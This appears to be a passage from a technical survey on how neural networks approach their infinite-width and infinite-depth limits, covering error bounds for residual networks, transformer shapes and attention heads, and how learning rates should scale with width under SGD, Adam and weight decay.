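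Each block barely changes h because of the factor 1/L. Blocks 500 and 501 of a 1,000-block network therefore receive almost the same vector, and ten successive blocks with one unit each have almost the same effect on h as one block with ten units. Over the whole network, LM random contributions of size 1/(LM) add up to about √(LM) · 1/(LM) = 1/√(LM) when D is fixed, so the product LM acts as the network's effective width.

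As L grows, the random part averages out and h follows the differential equation

dh/ds = E[v φ(u·h/D)]

where s = ℓ/L runs from 0 to 1 and E averages over the distribution of weights at that depth. Chizat proves that after a fixed number of training steps, and with D fixed, the distance from this limit is at most of order 1/L + 1/√(LM). The 1/L is the usual error from following a smooth curve in L straight steps, and the 1/√(LM) comes from sampling LM units instead of taking the full average. A 2022 bound by Ding and colleagues had 1/√M in the second place, so M had to grow. In Chizat's bound, M = 1 is enough.

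The argument relies on the units being nearly independent, and they remain so during training for any fixed number of steps. Each unit influences the others only through h and the backpropagated gradient, and it contributes only about 1/(LM) of either.

Chizat tested this with tanh networks of embedding dimension 10 on ten random examples. After 100 steps, when the limiting network had almost fitted the data, 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM) described the output error well, where L is the number of blocks and M is the number of units per block. By that formula, the error is 0.024 for 100 blocks with one unit each and 0.037 for ten blocks with ten units each.

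Chizat compares the trade-off to stochastic gradient descent, with 1/L corresponding to the learning rate and M to the batch size. For a given LM, wider blocks let the hardware do more of the computation in parallel but do not reduce the sampling error.

### Letting the embedding dimension grow

Real networks have a large D, which changes both the error and the right size for the random weights. If the entries of h are of order one, the entries of u must start at size √D for a unit's input u·h/D to be of order one as well, because a sum of D random terms of size √D is of order D.

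The update to u is proportional to v·b/D, where b is the rescaled gradient with entries of order one, so v also needs initial entries of size √D for its randomness to affect how u learns. If v starts much smaller, two units in the same block with the same u learn the same feature throughout training. If v starts much larger, training is stable only with a smaller learning rate for u, and the units inside the block hardly change.

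With entries of size √D, the LM random contributions to each coordinate of h add up to

√(LM) · √D/(LM) = √(D/(LM))

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, complete the picture by letting D go to infinity too. They prove that after a fixed number of gradient steps, the errors in the hidden states and in the output are, with high probability, at most a constant times

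1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D

The last term appears because the units and the output layer average over the D coordinates of h, and these averages fluctuate by about 1/√D. In the limit, the output becomes deterministic, while the coordinates stay random and behave like independent copies of one random process.

Increasing the embedding dimension D raises one term and lowers another. If their constants were equal, their sum would be smallest at D = √(LM), and any larger D would add more sampling error than it removed.

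If a sweep increases M and D together at a fixed depth of L = 32, with M = 4D, then √(D/(LM)) is 0.088 at every width. Such a sweep can still converge, but to the infinite-width limit of a 32-layer network, which differs from the joint limit. Chaintron and colleagues observed different limiting behaviour when D/(LM) stayed fixed as the network grew.

### Measured rates for hidden states and outputs

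To test the bound, Chaintron and colleagues trained 50-block tanh networks on ten random examples for 15 steps. They used a network with M = D = 2,000 as a stand-in for the limit. The root-mean-square error in the last hidden state closely followed

√[ (0.8 √(D/(LM)))² + (2.5/√D)² ]

with the two constants adjusted by hand. The stand-in itself has an error of about 0.1, so the measurements near that level are too high. Linear networks avoid this problem because the exact limit is computable. After five steps on one example, they followed the same law with constants 0.67 and 0.44.

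This is good evidence that the rate for hidden states cannot be improved in M and D. The 1/L term was too small to see in these experiments, so the evidence for it comes from Chizat, who trained 2,100 networks with L and M up to 200 and D up to 100. The fit was good unless D/(LM) was large, in which case errors could compound exponentially from block to block.

Outputs converged faster than the theorem guarantees. Chaintron and colleagues conjecture that the true rate is

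1/L + D/(LM) + 1/√D

without the square root in the middle. The output layer averages over the D coordinates of h, which shrinks the random errors from √(D/(LM)) to 1/√(LM). What remains comes from pairs of random errors that interact and leave a nonzero mean of order D/(LM). The formula matched the same tanh experiments with constants 0.15 and 0.9, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem's constant grows faster than exponentially with both the number of training steps and the number of training examples, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful for a normal training run. Even an ordinary exponential such as 2^T reaches 10³⁰ at T = 100 steps. The constants measured after 15 and 100 steps were far smaller than that, and Chaintron and colleagues expect that a better proof could weaken at least the dependence on the number of examples. Experiments so far support the form of the bound in short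 runs, but its size in long runs is unknown.

The proof also assumes a smooth nonlinearity, clipped gradients, no normalization layers and M at least proportional to D. Chaintron and colleagues suspect that the last condition is unnecessary and that it is enough for D/(LM) to go to zero.

### Ratios for models shaped like Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the shapes of three Meta language models. The table below compares them with two newer models whose shapes appear in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

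| Model | L | D | M | 1/L | √(D/(LM)) | 1/√D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.008 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 24 | 1,024 | 3,584 | 0.042 | 0.109 | 0.031 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 0.031 | 0.102 | 0.016 |

All the ratios are fairly small, and the sampling term is the largest in every row. If the constants were equal, doubling M in the 8B model would reduce the sum of the three terms from 0.141 to 0.114, while doubling D alone would raise it to 0.176. For outputs, the conjectured middle term D/(LM) is only 0.009 in the 8B model, and the limited depth would matter most.

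To estimate an error, each of these numbers must be multiplied by a constant that depends on the task, the nonlinearity and the length of training, and constants fitted on toy problems do not apply to other problems. The constant in front of 1/√D was 2.5 in the tanh experiment, almost six times the 0.44 in the linear one, although both problems were very simple. For an 8B-shaped network, the hidden-state error would be smallest at a D of about 2,100 with the tanh constants and about 450 with the linear ones. Neither figure is a reason to change the model's shape, and the network closest to its limit may not have the lowest loss.

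Llama 3 also lacks the theorem's branch multipliers. The table supports at most a comparison between similarly trained models within one family, where the larger models should be closer to the limit if the constants stay about the same.

The theorem does not cover mixture-of-experts models, so it is unclear what to count as M. Qwen 3 30B-A3B has 48 layers, D = 2,048 and 128 small MLPs of 768 units in each layer, but each token passes through only eight of these MLPs. Counting only the active units gives M = 6,144 and a sampling term of 0.083, while counting all of them gives M = 98,304 and a sampling term of 0.021.

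### Sixty-four times the parameters for half the error

The number of parameters P in the blocks is proportional to L·M·D. For a given P, the bound is smallest when D grows as P^(1/3) and LM as P^(2/3), and the error then falls as P^(−1/6). Halving the error therefore takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many parameters.

Llama 3 is close to an example. From the 8B to the 405B model, L, M and D all grow roughly fourfold, the sampling term falls from 0.094 to 0.049, and 1/√D falls by exactly half.

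With the conjectured rate for outputs, the best achievable error falls as P^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times the parameters. In the recommended shape, D and M then grow as P^(2/5) and L as P^(1/5), so the widths grow as the square of the depth. Chaintron and colleagues point out that practitioners also scale width faster than depth, citing Llama 3. This holds from 70B to 405B, but from 8B to 70B the depth grew 2.5 times while D only doubled.

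Finite-width errors may shrink even more slowly than these rates in long runs. If D grows as P^(1/3) to P^(2/5), the variance that a random output error of order 1/√D adds to the loss should fall as P^(−0.33) to P^(−0.40). In the language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared, the part of the loss that averaging removes fell much more slowly.

### How much each block should add

All of this assumes a branch multiplier that shrinks as 1/L. Another popular choice is 1/√L. In general, write

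h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + L^(−α) F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where F_ℓ is an attention or MLP block. With α = 1/2, the random contributions of L blocks add up to √L · 1/√L = 1, so the initial network applies a random transformation of order-one size. With α = 1, they add up to only 1/√L, and a very deep network starts out close to the identity.

The choice also decides whether a block can learn anything nonlinear. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, explain this with a block made of two single weights, F(h) = w₂w₁h. For L blocks to change h by an order-one amount in total, each must contribute about 1/L, which requires each weight to change by about L^(α−1). Expanding the product gives

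- a part linear in the weight changes: L^(−α) · L^(α−1) = 1/L
- a part with the product of both changes: L^(−α) · L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2)

The ratio of the product part to the linear part is L^(α−1). At α = 1/2 this is 1/√L, or 10% at 100 blocks, so each block becomes a linear function of its weights as depth grows. Each block is then lazy in the same sense as a network in the kernel regime, even though h still changes. Only α = 1 keeps the ratio constant at every depth. Dey and colleagues call the resulting parameterization CompleteP.

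Greg Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 that α = 1/2 works best in practice. They analysed blocks with a single weight matrix, which are linear in their weights and so have no product part to lose. Transformer blocks contain at least two matrices in a row, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

Dey and colleagues trained language models of 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate stayed the same at every depth with α = 1 but shifted in SP, in μP without a depth rule, and with α = 1/2. They then trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, using settings tuned at two layers:

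| Shape | Loss, μP | Loss, α = 1/2 | Loss, α = 1 | Compute saved by α = 1 over μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, D = 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| 179 layers, D = 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

The advantage holds for anyone who tunes a shallow model and trains a deep one. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of lazy blocks, since the other parameterizations may have performed worse partly because their two-layer settings no longer suited them. Tuning each parameterization separately at 179 layers would be a fairer test of the theory.

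Depth can substitute for hidden width in reducing the sampling error, but the 179-layer model in the table still had a higher loss than the 32-layer one under every rule. At a fixed number of parameters, its extra depth required a smaller D. Models stayed within 1% of the best loss at D/L as low as 11.8 with α = 1, and as low as 38.7 with μP. The best ratio rose with model size, as it would if D grew as the square of L.

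Dey and colleagues kept M = 4D. Chizat extends the rule to other shapes by scaling the product of the branch multiplier and the initial output weights as √D/(LM), which reduces to 1/(L√D) when M is proportional to D. If this product is too large by a factor of a, the network approaches a limit with lazy blocks, and for fixed D the error is of order 1/a + 1/L + a/√(LM). For LM = 10,000 and a large L, the error is smallest at a = 10, where it is about 0.2, ignoring constants. A finite ResNet can therefore be far from both the lazy limit and the limit in which blocks learn.

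### Attention heads

An attention head scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. The usual design sets the embedding dimension to D = H·k, where H is the number of heads per layer and k is the size of each key and query. Increasing D by adding heads leads to a different limit than increasing it by enlarging the keys and queries.

In their 2024 study of transformers, Bordelon and colleagues first let the head size k grow while keeping the number of heads H fixed. They show that SGD training stays stable in this limit only if attention scores are scaled by 1/k, as μP prescribes, instead of the usual 1/√k. With this scaling, each score before training is an average of k random products and has a standard deviation of about 1/√k. In the limit, every head therefore starts with scores of zero, receives the same updates and learns the same attention pattern,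 which makes multiple heads equivalent to one.

Vision transformers with 16 heads, trained for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5m, showed the start of this collapse. The differences between heads shrank as k grew with the factor 1/k but not with 1/√k, and the networks using 1/√k still trained well at the sizes tested. The theory predicts instability for 1/√k in the limit, so it need not appear at ordinary head sizes.

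Increasing the number of heads H while keeping the head dimension k fixed avoids the collapse. Each head then follows its own random path, so attention patterns remain different across heads, with a distribution that persists at infinite H. The output still becomes deterministic because it averages over the heads. At initialization, the squared error of the feature kernels in an eight-layer vision transformer fell as 1/H, even though each head had only four dimensions.

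Llama 3 follows this second route. Its three sizes have 32, 64 and 128 heads, all with k = 128. Chizat remarks that it is unclear whether larger heads would help. The infinite-head limit is therefore the better comparison for such models. It also suits the theorem of Chaintron and colleagues, which formally extends to attention if k stays bounded and the number of heads replaces M.

A bounded sampling term can still be large, though. If each head counts as one unit, the sampling ratio D/(LM) becomes D/(LH) = 128/L, which is 4.0 for the 8B model, 1.6 for the 70B and 1.0 for the 405B, so none of them would be near the limit. But each head writes to the embedding through 128 separate random directions. If each direction counts as a unit, the ratio is 1/L and the sampling term, its square root, is 0.18, 0.11 and 0.09. These lower figures are reasonable for the noise from the random output weights,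 but not for the noise from a head's attention pattern, which all its directions share. The theory does not establish how to combine the two.

Llama 3 also departs from the limit because its query heads share keys and values. Each layer has only 8 sets of keys and values at every model size, so 4, 8 or 16 query heads share each set, depending on the size. The infinite-head calculation assumes that heads are independent, but heads that share keys are not, and adding query heads does not add more independent keys.

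In the infinite-depth limit with α = 1/2, the weights inside attention and MLP blocks stay fixed. If k also goes to infinity, the attention scores remain zero throughout training and each head averages over tokens. With α = 1, attention keeps learning, but the random blocks contribute less structure to the initial network. Bordelon and colleagues saw this drawback in vision transformers, where the deeper models trained more slowly at first and ended with similar features.

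They also trained small language models on web text for 10,000 steps, starting from 4 layers with 8 heads of size 8. Adding heads lowered the loss whether the score factor was 1/k or 1/√k. With 1/k, enlarging the heads helped about as much as adding more, but with 1/√k it helped considerably more, which fits the idea that diverse heads are useful. Adding layers made little difference. The losses were still around 5, so these models are too weak to show which size to increase in a practical language model.

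### When the order of the limits does not matter

Many theorems first send the width to infinity and then the depth. Real networks have finite width and depth, so these results apply reliably only if the limits commute, meaning the network approaches the same behaviour whichever size grows first or faster. The limits do not commute in plain networks, where the behaviour depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/n.

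For residual networks with two-layer blocks and branches scaled by 1/L, Chaintron and colleagues bound the error over a fixed number of training steps. If the hidden width M is proportional to the embedding dimension D, the error is of order 1/√L + 1/√D, so it vanishes as L and D grow, whatever their relative rates. This was the first such proof for networks that learn features, and its bound has separate terms for depth and width instead of depending on their ratio.

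Branches scaled by 1/√L need a different proof because their randomness does not average out along depth. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) studies linear networks of width n with L blocks and one weight matrix per block. It proves that, with clipped gradients, the root-mean-square output error after a fixed number of steps is at most a constant times (1/√n + 1/√L). The width term cannot be improved because it is already present before training. For an input of unit size and n = 1,024, the untrained output has a typical magnitude between 0.044 and 0.052 at any depth, while the limit is zero.

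Zhang and Hayou show that after a single step without clipping, the average squared output grows without bound as depth increases at any fixed width. A few random initializations with enormous updates dominate this average, but almost every network is close to the limit when width and depth are both large. The median over random initializations is therefore a safer summary than the mean in experiments on deep networks without clipping.

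With nonlinear blocks, a further difficulty is that backpropagation reuses the transpose of each forward weight matrix, which correlates the features with the gradients. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) shows that this correlation survives at infinite width once training starts, but that depth suppresses it. Each of the L blocks contributes only about 1/L² to the correlation, compared with 1/L for the main effect of training, so the total over all blocks vanishes as 1/L.

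Yao and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by giving the backward pass an independent copy of the initial weights. At width 128 and moderate depth, the altered networks had nearly the same loss curves as ordinary ones under 1/√L scaling, but not under μP without a depth rule. After 30 epochs, the distance from the limit was consistent with a 1/L term plus a 1/n term. This supports taking the width and depth limits in either order for trained nonlinear networks, though again only for blocks with one weight matrix.

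Exchanging the limits is therefore safe only under a single rule for the branch multiplier. The 1/L and 1/√L rules lead to different limits, so a transformer trained under one should not be compared with the limit of the other. The proofs also fix the number of training steps as the network grows, and neither bound for trained networks controls how its constant behaves over a long training run.

For transformers, theory has so far described the infinite limit better than it has measured how far finite models are from it. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient flow is well defined for a network with infinitely many attention layers and heads, with any number of tokens. It also proves that gradient flow reaches a global minimum if the initial loss is small enough and the attention kernel meets a condition on the data. The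 model has no MLP blocks and keeps the key matrices fixed, and the results don't estimate how many heads or layers a finite transformer needs.

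## Checking the theory's learning-rate rules in long training runs

Most of the theorems so far assume a fixed number of training steps T, so their predictions could fail in long runs. The learning rate is useful for checking this because the theory predicts how it should change with the width n, which a sweep can test.

In real networks using standard parameterization (SP), the best learning rate often falls only as about 1/√n as width n grows. This seems to contradict Yang and Hu's limit of order 1/n on stable learning rates, which implies that the best rate should fall at least that fast. Going from width 256 to width 4,096 divides the learning rate by 16 under 1/n scaling and by 4 under 1/√n scaling.

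Possible reasons include how networks behave under very large steps, the choice of loss function, and a gradual loss of alignment between weight updates and activations.

### Catapults and the edge of stability

Gradient descent on a quadratic loss with curvature a multiplies the offset from the minimum by 1 − ηa at every step, where η is the learning rate. If η is above 2/a, this factor is below −1, so the offset flips sign and grows at each step. In the kernel limit with squared error, training therefore diverges once η exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the NTK. In a wide network, λ is close to the sharpness.

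Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, showed how a finite network can survive a larger rate. They used the two-layer linear network from the earlier example of finite step sizes, again in the NTK parameterization. With a target of 0 and λ for the kernel, its exact updates become

f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) · f
λ_new = λ + (ηf²/n) · (ηλ − 4)

If η lies between 2/λ and 4/λ, the output f grows at first. The change in λ is negative but negligible, because it carries a factor of 1/n. After about log n steps f has reached order √n, f²/n is no longer small, and λ drops quickly. Once λ is below 2/η, the error shrinks and training converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult mechanism. Iterating the equations with n = 1,000, η = 1.5 and a starting λ of 2 gives:

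| Step | Output f | Loss f²/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −7.8 | 30 | 1.97 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.17 |

Above 4/λ the second equation raises λ instead, and training diverges.

A series in 1/n cannot describe a catapult, because all its terms become comparable in size when f is of order √n. But kernel theory can become useful again after the catapult. When Lewkowycz and colleagues replaced a fully connected network with its linear expansion after ten steps, the linear model reached the same accuracy as the original network for learning rates up to about 4/λ.

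They found the same regimes in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared error, except that ReLU networks could train at learning rates up to about 12/λ. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) also derives a catapult for logistic and exponential losses, under conditions on how the classes separate.

A catapult happens in the first steps of training, and a related effect appears later. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that the sharpness usually rises until it reaches 2/η. In one small network with η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to 200. The weights then began to oscillate, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. Instead of diverging, the loss kept falling unevenly while the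 sharpness stayed near 200. When they lowered the learning rate, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new value of 2/η.

In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228 when the steps were too small to limit it. The rise is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at one value, although the learning rate and batch size still affect it strongly.

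Neither catapults nor the edge of stability explains a learning rate of order 1/√n. When the two-layer linear network starts in SP, its kernel λ is about n, because its n first-layer weights are each of order one. The thresholds 2/λ and 4/λ are then 2/n and 4/n, and even a limit of 12/λ would be of order 1/n. A catapult raises the largest usable rate only by a constant factor, but going from 1/n to 1/√n takes a factor of √n, which is 64 at width 4,096. The edge of stability can't explain how a network gets through its first steps without diverging, because the network reaches it only after those steps.

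Moritz Haas and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*. They analysed and simulated this network with squared error and found that its largest stable learning rate in SP fell as 1/n. In μP, the update equations do not depend on width.

### Outputs that diverge without harm

Haas and colleagues argue that the loss function is what makes the difference. Write the learning rate as n^(−α) and consider SGD in SP. Let χ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, and let z be the n activations of the last hidden layer, each of order one. One step changes the output weights by −ηχz. On another input with activations z′, the logits then change by

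−ηχ (z·z′) ~ n^(−α) · n = n^(1−α)

because the n products in z·z′ mostly add up. At α = 1/2 the logits grow as √n.

With squared error, the error signal χ is the output minus the target, so logits of order √n make χ of order √n. The next step is then √n times larger, and training blows up. With cross-entropy, χ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Its entries stay between −1 and 1 however large the logits become, so the gradients stay bounded even as the network becomes extremely confident.

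The hidden layers set the remaining limit. A hidden unit receives a gradient of order 1/√n, since that is the size of an output weight, and it has n inputs. One step therefore changes it by about

n^(−α) · (1/√n) · n = n^(1/2−α)

| Learning rate | Logits | Change in hidden units | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | order 1 | 1/√n | stable | stable |
| between 1/n and 1/√n | grow with n | shrinks with n | diverges | stable |
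| 1/√n | √n | order 1 | diverges | stable, hidden layers learn |
| above 1/√n | grow | grows | diverges | diverges |

Under cross-entropy, the standard parameterization (SP) has a feature-learning limit at a learning rate of order 1/√n, where n is the width. The limit is imperfect because the first layer has only d inputs per unit, so it changes by about 1/n and stops learning as the width grows.

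The proof assumes a fixed number of steps and a batch size of one, so it does not establish what happens in long runs. Haas and colleagues tested these experimentally, training perceptrons up to 16,384 units wide on image and synthetic data. In deep perceptrons trained with SGD, the best learning rate fell with width n, roughly as 1/√n under cross-entropy and as 1/n under squared error. GPT-style models up to width 4,096 also followed 1/√n when trained with SGD and cross-entropy. Changing the loss function affected performance much more in SP than in μP, where the logits do not diverge under either loss. This difference is harder to explain without the theory.

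The explanation is less complete for Adam. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so a step changes every weight by about η. A hidden unit with n aligned inputs then moves by about ηn, so the learning rate should scale as 1/n, even under cross-entropy. In deep perceptrons trained with Adam, the best rate usually did shrink about as fast as 1/n or faster. In GPT-style models it scaled as about 1/√n, but the exponent moved from −1/2 towards −1 when Haas and colleagues removed the trainable scale parameters in the normalization layers.

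These parameters behave like a first layer, which needs a learning rate that doesn't shrink with width. A single learning rate for the whole model is therefore a compromise, and normalization may limit the harm when hidden-layer weights change too much. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that 1/√n is the right scaling.

### How alignment sets the learning rate

Another explanation is that a unit with n inputs may change by less than ηn when each of its weights changes by η. The dot product of two vectors with n entries of order one is of order n if the vectors point the same way, but only √n if they are unrelated, because the products of their entries have random signs. The unit's output therefore changes by order ηn if the weight changes are fully aligned with the inputs, and by order η√n if they are unaligned. Keeping this change at order one requires a learning rate of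 order 1/n with full alignment and 1/√n without it, which is exactly the gap in the puzzle.

Full alignment is right for the first step on a single example, because the gradient of a weight matrix is a multiple of the activations that entered it. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, questioned whether it lasts. If ΔW and Δz are the changes in a layer's weights and inputs since the start, its output is

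(W + ΔW)(z + Δz) = Wz + ΔW z + W Δz + ΔW Δz

and each of the last three terms can have its own degree of alignment. For SP they derive the following largest stable rates, given here without constants:

| Layer | SGD, full | SGD, none | Adam, full | Adam, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | √n | √n | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1 | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n |

"Full" and "none" describe how much the updates align with the activations. Both cases assume that the initial output weights W do not align with the feature changes Δz. Yang and Hu assume that they do, which is why they initialize μP's output layer with such small weights. Without that alignment, SP can learn features in the infinite-width limit if each layer has its own learning rate.

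To measure alignment, Everett and colleagues trained transformers with eight blocks and up to 26.8 billion parameters for 50,000 steps. They computed the exponent p for which a layer's output is n^p times the typical weight times the typical input, so p is 0.5 with no alignment and 1 with full alignment. With Adam, p peaked above 0.9 in the output layer under μP but only between 0.7 and 0.8 under SP. In the MLP layers, p stayed at 0.8 or below. At n = 4,096, n^p is 776 when p is 0.8, compared with 64 for no alignment and 4,096 for full alignment.

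The best learning rates were clearer evidence than these intermediate exponents. Everett and colleagues set each layer's rate by one of the two rules, then searched for the best common multiplier at each width. If a rule is correct, that multiplier should not change with width. With Adam and the full-alignment rule, it varied only as n^(−0.05) in SP and n^(−0.06) in μP. With the no-alignment rule, it fell as n^(−0.58) to n^(−0.69) in SP, μP and the NTK parameterization, which is roughly the 1/√n reduction that this rule omits.

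Although the measurements showed partial alignment, Adam's best learning rates did not follow the no-alignment rule, even after 50,000 steps. The losses distinguished the two rules less clearly. In the largest μP model, the no-alignment rule gave a loss of 2.590 and the full-alignment rule 2.599. In SP, the full-alignment rule did slightly better, with 2.572 against 2.575. The SP result also shows that much of SP's apparent disadvantage comes from using one learning rate for every layer.

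The result was different when Everett and colleagues multiplied Adam's updates by the size of the existing weights. The no-alignment rule then clearly did best, with a loss of 2.577 against 2.675 in SP. Under that rule, the learning rate doesn't change with width.

### What the exponent misses

Haas and colleagues object that Everett's exponent mixes the initial weights with the updates. In a hidden layer of width n under μP, the initial weights have size 1/√n and the updates have size 1/n. At n = 4,096 the initial weights are 64 times larger, so they determine the measured size of the matrix. If perfectly aligned updates contribute as much to the output as the initial weights do, and the two contributions are independent, the total is only √2 times larger than at initialization. The exponent p is then 0.54, which would be read as almost no alignment despite the perfectly aligned updates.

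They therefore measured ΔW z and W Δz separately, taking ΔW as the change since the start of training. They also replaced the ordinary size of the matrix with its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. In transformers trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, alignment declined over time. But after about 2,000 batches it depended very little on width, and the exponents were much closer to 0 than to the −0.5 needed to explain the puzzle.

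The output layer's initial weights also stayed aligned with the feature changes, contrary to the assumption behind Everett's table. This alignment should make logits grow with width in SP, even when every layer uses its μP learning rate. Haas and colleagues saw this growth on CIFAR-10, and on image data the best learning rate under this scheme fell with width. In language models, the vocabulary is usually much larger than the embedding dimension, which may hide the growth until the models are very wide.

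### Why large batches break alignment

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, trained 20-block LLaMA-style models with embedding dimensions from 128 to 2,048 for 20,000 steps. They found that μP's alignment assumptions held only briefly at the start of training.

Their argument concerns the batch size. Consider one unit with n inputs and a batch of B tokens. Token b has input vector z_b and error signal g_b, whose signs are random. After an SGD step, the unit's output on token i changes by

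−(η/B) · [ g_i (z_i·z_i) + Σ_{b≠i} g_b (z_b·z_i) ]

The first term is the token's own contribution, which has size n because z_i aligns perfectly with itself. The second is interference from all the other tokens. Each of its terms has size √n and a random sign, so B of them add up to about √(Bn). The interference is therefore about √(B/n) times as large as the token's own contribution.

The infinite-width limit takes the number of inputs to a layer, n, to infinity with the batch size B fixed, so the interference vanishes. Kosson and colleagues had 1,048,576 tokens in each batch and at most 6,144 inputs to a layer. By this estimate, interference was 13 times as large as the token's own contribution in the widest layer, and 90 times as large in a layer with 128 inputs.

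They define update alignment as the size of the change in a layer's output divided by the size of the update and the size of the input. Both contributions above are independent, so their squares add. The update has size (η/B)·√(Bn) and the input √n, which gives

alignment ≈ √(1/n + 1/B)

When B is much smaller than n, this is 1/√B, regardless of the width. When B is much larger than n, it is 1/√n, the same as for a random matrix.

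Real gradients from different tokens also share a common direction. If φ is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the mean squared deviation from it, the formula becomes approximately

√(1/n + 1/B + φ/(1+φ))

| Tokens per batch | φ | Alignment, n = 128 | Alignment, n = 2,048 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.251 | 1.1 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.1 | 0.314 | 0.302 | 1.0 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0001 | 0.089 | 0.024 | 3.7 |
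| 1,048,576 | 0 | 0.088 | 0.022 | 4.0 |

Early in training, the tokens push the weights in similar directions, φ is large, and alignment hardly depends on width. As the network learns the easy patterns, φ falls and alignment starts to depend on width. This explains why μP's assumption can hold at first and fail later, even with the same batch size. The theoretical model treats tokens as independent and uses plain SGD, so it explains the trend better than it predicts exact values.

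The weights' alignment with the inputs also changes during training. It starts at 1/√n because the initial weights are unrelated to the inputs. As accumulated updates replace the initial weights, the alignment of the weights can approach that of the updates. In μP's theory, the ratio of update alignment to weight alignment should be of order √n, or about 45 at n = 2,048. Halfway through the LLaMA runs, Kosson and colleagues measured a ratio of about 1 in all layers, at both the smallest and the largest width.

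### How weight decay evens out the updates

This ratio determines how far a layer moves in relative terms:

relative change in output = (update alignment / weight alignment) · (relative change in weights)

To keep the output changes equal across widths, relative weight changes must shrink as 1/√n if the ratio grows as √n, but should be the same at every width if the ratio is 1.

AdamW controls these relative changes in a way that is easy to overlook. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηω, where ω is the weight-decay coefficient, and adds an update of size about η to each weight. If the update is perpendicular to the weights, the typical weight size ρ follows

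ρ²_new = (1 − ηω)² ρ² + η²

Growth and decay balance when ρ² ≈ η/(2ω). The relative update is then η/ρ ≈ √(2ηω), so in a long run it depends only on the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay ω.

In μP with Adam, a model 16 times as wide gets one sixteenth of the learning rate. The effect late in training depends on what happens to ω:

| Setting for the wider model | η | ω | Relative update late in training |
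|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the narrow model | 0.008 | 0.1 | 4% |
| μP, weight decay unchanged | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 1% |
| μP, weight decay multiplied by 16 | 0.0005 | 1.6 | 4% |

The last row is "independent" weight decay, which keeps ηω constant. This cancels μP's reduction of the relative updates, and it worked better than unchanged weight decay for reusing a learning rate across widths. With unchanged weight decay, the best base learning rate rose from 0.008 at width 128 to 0.064 at width 2,048. With independent weight decay, it was 0.008 at four of the five widths and 0.016 at the other. The best losses at width 2,048 were nearly equal, at 2.798 and 2.801, so the choice of weight decay hardly affected the quality of a well-tuned model.

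These runs also change the weight norms and the shape of the schedule, so they don't isolate alignment. In a second experiment that comes closer, Kosson and colleagues held the weight norms at their initial values, so that the learning rate set the relative update directly. In runs of 100 steps, the best learning rate fell with width much as μP's fixed-step theory predicts, but in runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps it hardly changed with width.

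The remaining effect of μP's learning-rate scaling comes at the start of training, before the weights reach their balance, when the wide model takes steps 16 times smaller. Kosson and colleagues interpret this as an extra warmup. When they replaced the scaling with an exponential warmup, the best learning rate again stayed at 0.008 for widths of 128, 512 and 2,048. With a longer linear warmup, the learning rate did not transfer as well across widths.

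Turning off weight decay did not restore alignment. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing, and after t steps the relative update is roughly 1/√t regardless of the learning rate. This also makes relative updates more similar across widths, but gives less control over their size.

ResNets on ImageNet lost alignment in the same way, because the positions in an image add to the effective batch size. Independent weight decay still transferred the learning rate across widths better, though not as well as in the LLaMA models. As width grew, the best learning rate fell for training loss but rose for validation loss, probably because large steps also reduce overfitting. The extra warmup made little difference.

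### What each group measured

| Study | Object | Norm | Length of run | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | whole weight matrix | typical entry | 50,000 steps | partial, changes over time |
| Haas and colleagues | accumulated update | operator norm | about 2,000 batches | declines, nearly the same at all widths |
| Kosson and colleagues | update from one step | typical entry | 20,000 steps | depends on width after a short start |

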